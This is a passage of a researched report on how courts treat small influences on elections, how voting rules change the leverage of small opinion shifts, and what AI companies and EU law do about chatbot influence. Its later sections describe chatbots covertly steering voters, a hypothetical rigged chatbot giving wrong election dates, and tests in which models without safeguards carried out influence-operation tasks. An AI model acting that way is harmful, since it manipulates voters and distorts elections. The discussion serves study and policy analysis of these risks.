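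British judges presume that an election stands. The law quoted in *Baxter v Fear & Ors* protects a local election from officials' mistakes if the election substantially followed the law and the mistakes did not affect the result. In *Morgan v Simpson*, the Court of Appeal held in 1974 that an election must meet both conditions to stand. The case came from Croydon in London, where officials had rejected 44 ballot papers because polling staff had not stamped them. The winner's margin was 11 votes, and the other candidate would have won by seven if the 44 papers had counted. Because the rejected ballots still existed, the judges could work out exactly what the result would have been without the mistake.

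Under this reading, a trivial mistake can void an election if the margin is small enough. In a later case reproduced in Election Judgments, the judges accepted that either failing could be enough to void an election, but refused to do so for trivial breaches, since no election is perfect.

Fraud and other campaign offences fall under separate rules. LCCSA's *In the Matter of a Local Government Election for the Bordesley Green* (2005) reports that judges voided the 2004 elections in two Birmingham wards because postal-vote fraud was widespread enough to affect the results. An offence by the winner or the winner's agents is a ground for challenge in its own right, according to the Law Commission's list in Local Government Lawyer's *Electoral Petitions*.

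The Runcorn result also went to court, where Graham Moore, who had received 50 votes, alleged a fraudulent or mistaken count. According to the Law Gazette, he also complained that Royal Mail had not delivered his party's leaflets, and produced statements from four people who had not received one. The court dismissed his petition in November 2025, and he had to pay the other side's costs.

### Austria's 77,769 postal votes

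In Austria's presidential run-off of 22 May 2016, Alexander Van der Bellen received 2,251,517 votes and Norbert Hofer 2,220,654, a difference of 30,863. Hofer's Freedom Party challenged the result, and the Austrian Constitutional Court (2016) found that officials in 14 districts had broken the rules on postal votes, for example by opening envelopes before the full election board was present. Parties nominate the board members so that they can watch one another.

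None of the witnesses had noticed any sign of manipulation. The judges annulled the vote anyway, reasoning that the rules exist to make abuse impossible and that hardly anyone could ever prove a particular case of it. In the worst case they considered, all 77,769 affected postal votes in eleven of the districts would have gone to Hofer, and he would have won by 53,738. The whole country had to vote again because, in a partial repeat, some people who had voted outside their home district could have voted twice.

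The judges also objected that the interior ministry had given early results to selected media and research institutes while people were still voting. Hours before the polls closed, the Austrian Press Agency reported that Hofer was likely to win. The judges held that this could also have influenced the result in such a close election.

Neuwirth and Schachermayer (2016), in *Some Statistics Concerning the Austrian Presidential Election 2016*, calculated how likely it was that the irregular postal count had reversed the result. Hofer received 44 percent of the 77,769 votes in that count and would have needed 64 percent to win. They used the 106 other districts to predict his postal vote from his vote at polling stations, and put the probability that he had really won at about 1.3 in 10 billion. Including three more doubtful districts raised it to about 5 in 100 million. Researchers at the University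 of Michigan Center for Political Studies found no sign of fraud.

The judges had already considered this kind of argument. They accepted that the affected districts looked statistically normal, but held that they must not decide the case by how probable manipulation was, because the rules also have to protect voters from a government that cheats. The court's president, Gerhart Holzinger, later said there had been no alternative to annulment. His position makes sense as a way to enforce the rules, but the ruling gives no reason to believe that Hofer had won. Van der Bellen won the repeat in December by 53.8 percent to 46.2 (Jenny 2016, *Alexander Van der Bellen's victory*).

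### Romania's online campaign

Călin Georgescu won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 2.1 million votes, or 23 percent. PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election* describes him as almost unknown a few weeks earlier. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence reports that described a network of some 25,000 TikTok accounts promoting Georgescu. On 6 December, less than two days before the run-off, the judges unanimously annulled the whole election on their own initiative.

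OSW's *Romania* (2024) reports that the judges found Georgescu's campaign had used non-transparent digital technologies and artificial intelligence in breach of the electoral code, which denied the other candidates equal opportunities. They also found that its funding was not transparent. Most of the published evidence concerned coordinated accounts and paid promotion, so the case is weak evidence about how AI itself can affect voters.

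Unlike the Austrian judges, the Romanian judges did not compare the number of affected votes with the margin. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Marcel Ciolacu, who came third. If the voters the campaign won for Georgescu would otherwise have stayed at home, it must have brought him at least about one in six of his votes to put him in the run-off. The race for second place was far closer, so the campaign could much more easily have decided who would face him.

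*The Second Round that Wasn't* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) called the annulment of Romania's presidential election extreme and deeply concerning, and noted that the same judges had declined to annul the first round four days earlier. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, recommended in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) that courts annul elections on their own initiative only in exceptional circumstances and under clear rules, and that they not rely solely on classified intelligence. It did not judge the Romanian facts. According to Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*, the Commission also wants courts to annul only when this does less harm than accepting a flawed result. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election,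 which Nicușor Dan won in May 2025.

### Could a court annul an election over lawful persuasion?

In most of these cases, judges first looked for a breach of the law and then asked whether it could have affected the result. A chatbot that argues for a candidate usually breaks no law, so a complaint about it would fail at the first step. The Austrian judges held that free elections do not require protection from purely private influence, even on large numbers of voters. They objected to early results that came from the ministry, but not to voters who posted their completed ballots online. By that reasoning, a court could void an election because a ministry's chatbot favoured a candidate, but not because a company's chatbot gave the same answers.

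German judges can treat private influence on voters as an electoral error only in severe cases. *Fragen zur unzulässigen Wahlbeeinflussung durch Private* (2025), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, explains that someone must have used coercion, pressure or something similarly serious. Voters must also have had no adequate defence, such as help from the police or the courts, or a rival campaign's reply. Lies generally don't qualify, because opponents can answer them.

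Hidden persuasion by a chatbot might meet the second condition, since a rival campaign cannot answer private conversations it never sees. It would probably fail the first, because judges would find it hard to call the chatbot's influence coercion if it changed the mind of one person in 100. But in a close election that can be enough to change who wins a seat, so a tiny effect could pass the test of relevance and still fail the test of seriousness.

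If a legislature did make such persuasion unlawful, the Austrian method would be far too easy to satisfy. If 8 percent of voters had asked a biased chatbot about an evenly divided election, judges would give all those votes to the loser, which would change the margin by about 8 points. Margins in large national elections average about 7 points, and if they follow the exponential pattern described earlier, a court could annul roughly two-thirds of those elections. The Supreme Court of India (1954) ruled instead that an election tribunal may not rely on possibilities and conjecture. Under that rule, the sample-size problem would defeat almost every complaint about a small AI effect.

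Legal deadlines are also short. A challenge to an Austrian presidential election must reach the court within a week of the official result, and the judges must decide within four weeks. British petitioners have 21 days to file. An investigator would have to obtain and analyse a company's logs within those limits.

Courts could deal more easily with an AI system that stopped people from voting than with one that changed how they voted. German criminal law punishes anyone who deceives a person into not voting or casting an invalid ballot, but does not cover lies about candidates. If someone rigged a chatbot to give 3,000 people the wrong election date, a judge could compare 3,000 with the margin, much as the Berlin judges did with voters who left the queues. If the chatbot argued for one candidate instead, the judge would first have to decide how many of the 3,000 it had persuaded.

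## Which rules and safeguards reduce the leverage of small shifts?

Courts can rarely undo the effect of a small AI influence after a vote, so protection has to come beforehand. Such an influence changes a side's chance of winning by roughly the shift in the population's opinion multiplied by the leverage. A body can change the leverage by changing its decision rule, and AI companies and governments can make the shift smaller.

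### Raising the required majority

A supermajority rule raises the threshold but leaves it just as sharp. Suppose forecasters expect half the voters to support a proposal, with 3 points of shared uncertainty. If the proposal needs a simple majority, each point of extra support adds about 13 percentage points to its chance of passing. If it needs 60 percent, each point adds 0.05 percentage points. For a proposal with expected support of 60 percent, the two figures are reversed.

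Florida's 60 percent threshold for constitutional amendments made a 2024 vote closer than it would have been under simple majority rule. Voters approved the threshold in 2006 with about 58 percent in favor. In 2024 an amendment to protect access to abortion won 57.2 percent and failed, so its supporters needed to win over fewer than 3 more in every 100 voters. Under simple majority rule, its opponents would have had to win over more than 7 in every 100 to stop it.

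The drawback is that a minority can keep the existing law. A company or campaign needs less influence than before to block a change and more to pass one. The higher threshold suits decisions that are hard to reverse, such as independence, but it does little for ordinary laws, where keeping a bad rule can be as harmful as adopting one. Sponsors also adapt by writing proposals that they expect to win just over 60 percent, so more results fall near the new threshold.

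### Voting twice

A citizen-initiated amendment to Nevada's constitution passes only if voters approve it at two consecutive general elections, two years apart, according to The Nevada Independent's *Tracking 2026 Nevada ballot measures* (2026). Three recent proposals went through both votes.

| Proposal | First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-five primaries and ranked-choice voting | 53% (2022) | 47% (2024) | Failed |
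| Voter identification | 73.2% (2024) | More than 62% (2026) | Passed |
| Right to abortion | Passed (2024) | Nearly two-thirds (2026) | Passed |

The figures for the failed proposal come from Ballotpedia's *Voters in Nevada must approve Question 6, related to abortion* (2024). Those for the 2026 votes come from Nevada News and Views' *Nevada Went Blue, and Still Backed Voter ID* (2026) and WORLD's *Nevada voters cement abortion access into state constitution* (2026). If one statewide vote had been enough, the 2022 result would have changed Nevada's election system, but two years later most voters opposed the change. Support fell by 6 points, far more than any plausible AI effect. The case shows that the rule can stop a short-lived majority, whatever produced it.

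How much a two-vote rule reduces the effect of a small influence depends on how long the influence lasts. Suppose both votes look even and each has 3 points of independent uncertainty, so the proposal has a 25 percent chance of passing both. A 1-point shift that fades before the second vote raises that chance to about 32 percent. A shift that lasts through both votes raises it to about 40 percent, and this 15-point gain is slightly larger than the 13-point gain from the same shift in a single vote.

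Requiring a proposal to pass two votes two years apart can protect against brief influence in its favor. Persuasive conversations lose much of their effect within a month, so probably hardly any of it would remain by the second vote. An assistant that leans the same way for years would influence both votes, although auditors would have time to notice the lean. The rule doesn't protect against brief influence opposing the proposal, because opponents need to win only one of the two votes.

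Under this protection, supporters must wait two years for a change they have already won. Repeating only the votes that end within a point of a tie would delay fewer changes, but it would hardly reduce leverage, because a small shift can push a result into or out of the range that triggers a repeat. In an even race with 3 points of uncertainty, the leverage of a temporary shift stays at about 13, and that of a lasting shift rises to about 15.

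### More seats, or a lottery

Proportional representation replaces one large threshold with many small ones. In Germany, a shift of 0.08 percentage points is worth about half a seat in the 630-member Bundestag, unless it carries a party over the 5 percent legal threshold. Crossing that threshold in 2025 would have given the BSW about 34 seats. A lower threshold would make that jump smaller. In the Netherlands, the threshold is one 150th of the vote (0.67 percent), and a party that crosses it gains a single seat.

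Lower thresholds let more parties into parliament, which can make it harder to form a government. Dutch voters elected 17 parties in 2021, and the coalition talks took 299 days, a national record.

A random ballot, in which one randomly drawn vote decides the outcome, goes further, because a 1-point shift always adds 1 point to a side's chance of winning. A mixed rule could use chance only when the vote is fairly close. For example, a side could always lose with less than 40 percent of the votes and always win with more than 60, with its chance of winning rising steadily in between. The table gives the leverage of all four rules when the forecast has 3 points of uncertainty.

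| Expected support | Simple majority | 60% required | Lottery between 40% and 60% | Random ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 | 0.05 | 5 | 1 |
| 55% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 13 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 65% | Almost 0 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 1 |

The lottery has to cover a wide range to reduce leverage much. If it applied only between 49.5 and 50.5 percent, leverage in an even race would still be about 13.

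The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that with three or more options, the random ballot, in which one randomly drawn voter decides, is essentially the only method that never rewards a dishonest vote and never picks an option that everyone ranks below another. But few people would accept it for choosing a president. If 30 percent of voters supported a candidate whom the other 70 percent considered dangerous, that candidate would win three times in ten. Fringe candidates with a combined 2 percent of the vote would win one election in 50. The losers would also have to trust that the draw was fair, which a recount could not verify.

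The results are less arbitrary in a large legislature. If each of the 435 US House districts chose its winner by drawing one ballot at random, a 1-point national swing would bring a party about four more seats on average, compared with 9 to 13 under the present system, and each party's share of seats would be close to its share of votes. But a representative with 70 percent support would lose three elections in ten, so voters could no longer reliably reward good work. Paying for a small shift in opinion would also become worthwhile in places where it now isn't. At 60 percent support, a 1-point shift has about 20 times as much effect under a random ballot as under majority rule.

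### Recounts

A recount finds mistakes in counting. *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2023*, by FairVote, an American group that campaigns for electoral reform, found 36 recounts in 6,929 statewide elections. Three reversed the result, and in each, the leader's margin in the first count was less than 0.06 percent of the two main candidates' votes. Recounts changed the margin by an average of 551 votes, or 0.03 percent.

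Hidden persuasion of everyone who asks chatbots about an election would change the margin by about 0.16 points, five times as much as the average recount does. A recount cannot undo that change, because persuaded voters cast valid ballots. The hand recount in Minnesota's 1st district, which changed Johnson's lead by only seven votes, confirmed what voters had marked on their ballots but could not show why they had voted that way.

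Recounts also cost money, and they can add to doubts about a result that was never close. FairVote reports that a Colorado candidate for secretary of state who lost by 14 points paid $256,000 for a recount and gained 13 votes. The group recommends automatic recounts only when the margin is below 0.1 percent. As of November 2026, 26 states and Washington, DC, have some form of automatic recount (Greene, 2026, *How Do Election Recounts Work*).

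### Protecting a panel's independence

The table adds three possible remedies to the earlier example of a nine-member committee that shares one assistant. Members and assistants are each right 70 percent of the time, and members with an assistant follow it half the time.

| Panel | The majority is right |
|---|---|
| Nine members who work alone | 90% |
| Nine members, one shared assistant | 75% |
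| Fifteen members, one shared assistant | 73% |
| Nine members, three assistants with unrelated errors | 85% |
| Nine members, three assistants with similar errors | 77% |

Adding members makes this panel slightly worse, because a larger group is more likely to follow the assistant's mistakes. Fifteen members who worked alone would be right 95 percent of the time, so enlarging the panel is worthwhile only if the new members judge independently.

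Giving members different assistants helps a lot if the assistants make unrelated mistakes. Most of the benefit disappears in the last row, where their errors have a correlation of 0.75, close to the figure from the earlier comparison of three companies' forecasting models. That correlation may be too high, because the comparison probably overstated how much the models' flaws overlap. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because members can consult any chatbot at home.

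A simpler safeguard is to have every member record a vote, with reasons, before discussing the case or consulting an assistant. The chair can see how many members changed their minds afterwards, and whether they all moved in the same direction. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on an AI system's wrong suggestions when the design forced them to think first, for example by making them decide before seeing the suggestion. Participants liked the most effective designs least. People may also defend a recorded vote despite a good argument against it, so the first ballot works better if it is secret and not binding.

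Extra reviewers can reduce the effect of one AI-assisted review on a borderline paper. The earlier estimate for the 2024 machine-learning conference implies that one AI-assisted review among four would add about 3 percentage points to an even chance of acceptance. Adding two human reviews would reduce that to roughly 2 points if the conference's cut-off worked the same way. Conferences can limit the extra work by adding reviewers only for papers near the cut-off, but they already struggle to find reviewers. A new reviewer who uses the same assistant as the others will also tend to notice the same problems.

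Panels could also draw lots among the cases in the middle, which they cannot rank. In 2021 the NeurIPS machine-learning conference sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about 23 percent of them. In 2022 the British Academy began awarding its small research grants by lottery among the applications that reviewers judged good enough to fund. A small shift in the reviews can't decide who wins such a lottery, but it can still decide who enters it. Applicants who believe that their work is clearly better may reasonably object to having the same chance as everyone else.

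### What AI companies did before the midterms

Companies can reduce the reach and effect of their chatbots' influence. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company refused political advertisements and prohibited users from mass-producing campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. It also showed voting information from the non-profit Democracy Works, which compiles it with election officials, and live vote counts from the Associated Press.

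Anthropic displayed a banner that sent users who asked about registration or polling places to TurboVote, a service run by the same non-profit. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports tests of two models on 600 requests, half harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time. In simulated attempts to run influence operations over several messages, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90 percent of the time. Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run such an operation without human help. With safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, Opus 4.7 and another model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half of the tasks.

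Both models scored at least 95 percent on even-handedness, which measures whether a model gives opposing views the same depth and quality of treatment. A model could do this and still name the same party's candidate almost every time a voter asks for the best match. Claude named the Democrat in nearly all of the Texas answers about the cost of living that Voting Monitor collected.

By contrast, xAI had no clear election policy in June 2026, and its chatbot Grok would endorse candidates, according to *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026). The net shift can increase if only some companies make their assistants neutral. Suppose 3 percent of voters ask for voting suggestions, half of them from an assistant that moves 2 in 100 users towards the Democrats and half from one that moves 2 in 100 towards the Republicans. The two effects cancel. If only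 the first assistant becomes neutral, the Republicans gain 0.03 percentage points.

Campaigns can also avoid a company's rules by running a model themselves. DeepSeek V3.2, one of the models in the basic-income experiment, is free to download. The large companies' restrictions therefore protect people who ask a popular assistant more than people a campaign contacts directly.

Independent audits have found mixed results. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots in October, which found that 13.9 percent of answers about voting procedures were wrong or outdated and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter. Claude gave such answers about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten, although both companies had partnered with Democracy Works. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.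 When NPR's reporter pressed five chatbots for a list of candidates to vote for, four supplied one.

Other audits used different questions and got different numbers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. In one study that CyberScoop describes, two models' errors had fallen to zero in three states by 2026, but ChatGPT left candidates out of 88.9 percent of its lists for governors' primaries. States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 answers and found that chatbots sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Audits can pressure companies to fix specific errors, but their methods vary too much to show whether chatbots as a whole improved during the year.

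The strictest safeguard, refusing to discuss how to vote, also has drawbacks. Atkinson and Saproza's German study suggested that a chatbot's advice could help many voters, especially those with little interest in politics. Bernard notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic measure bias, both count it against a model if it refuses to discuss certain political topics.

### Disclosure

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, according to Reed Smith (2026). The same article covers deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Another part requires AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry a machine-readable mark. Providers of systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply with this requirement, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

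These duties may do little against persuasion. In the experiment on disclosure notices described earlier, a notice weakened the chatbot's effect only when it revealed the chatbot's persuasive intent and practices. A useful label would therefore have to state the chatbot's purpose, which people with a hidden purpose have the most reason to leave out. Labels also invite false accusations, because warnings that a chatbot is biased weaken its influence even when they are untrue.

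### European rules on influencing votes

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its maker intends it to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. Such a system may enter the EU market only after a risk assessment. In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the draft covers campaign chatbots that promote a candidate or policy, AI that targets political advertisements, and applications that match voters with parties. It leaves out tools that voters never encounter directly, such as those that write campaign material or analyse donors.

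The test is intention, so an assistant that leans towards one party by accident falls outside it, however many voters it reaches. The draft also exempts general-purpose chatbots with sufficient safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice or offering only neutral facts. EPD reads this to mean that a chatbot without such safeguards could count as a voter advice tool, but says the Commission should state the rule more clearly. A company could then find it safest in Europe to have its chatbot refuse certain questions, even though the company's own bias tests reward answering them.

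None of this has affected an election yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). France will therefore elect its next president in spring 2027, before they apply. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

A separate regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires each political advertisement to carry a label showing who paid for it, what it cost and, if it was targeted, which audience it was aimed at. The European Commission opened a pilot public database of online political advertisements on 12 October 2026, according to its *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Researchers can use such a database to see who tried to reach a narrow group of voters, which they cannot do with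 private chatbot conversations. Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising in the EU, so new parties lost a cheap way to reach voters.

Laws elsewhere mostly target faked images and voices. South Korea bans deepfakes in election campaigns during the 90 days before a vote. Brazil's electoral court prohibited them in 2024 and barred campaigns from using chatbots that pretend to be a candidate or another real person. In the United States, such rules must comply with the constitutional protection of free speech. A federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election content on that ground in August 2025. A law against a truthful chatbot that argues for a candidate would face a stronger objection, because election campaigns are supposed to persuade voters with true statements.
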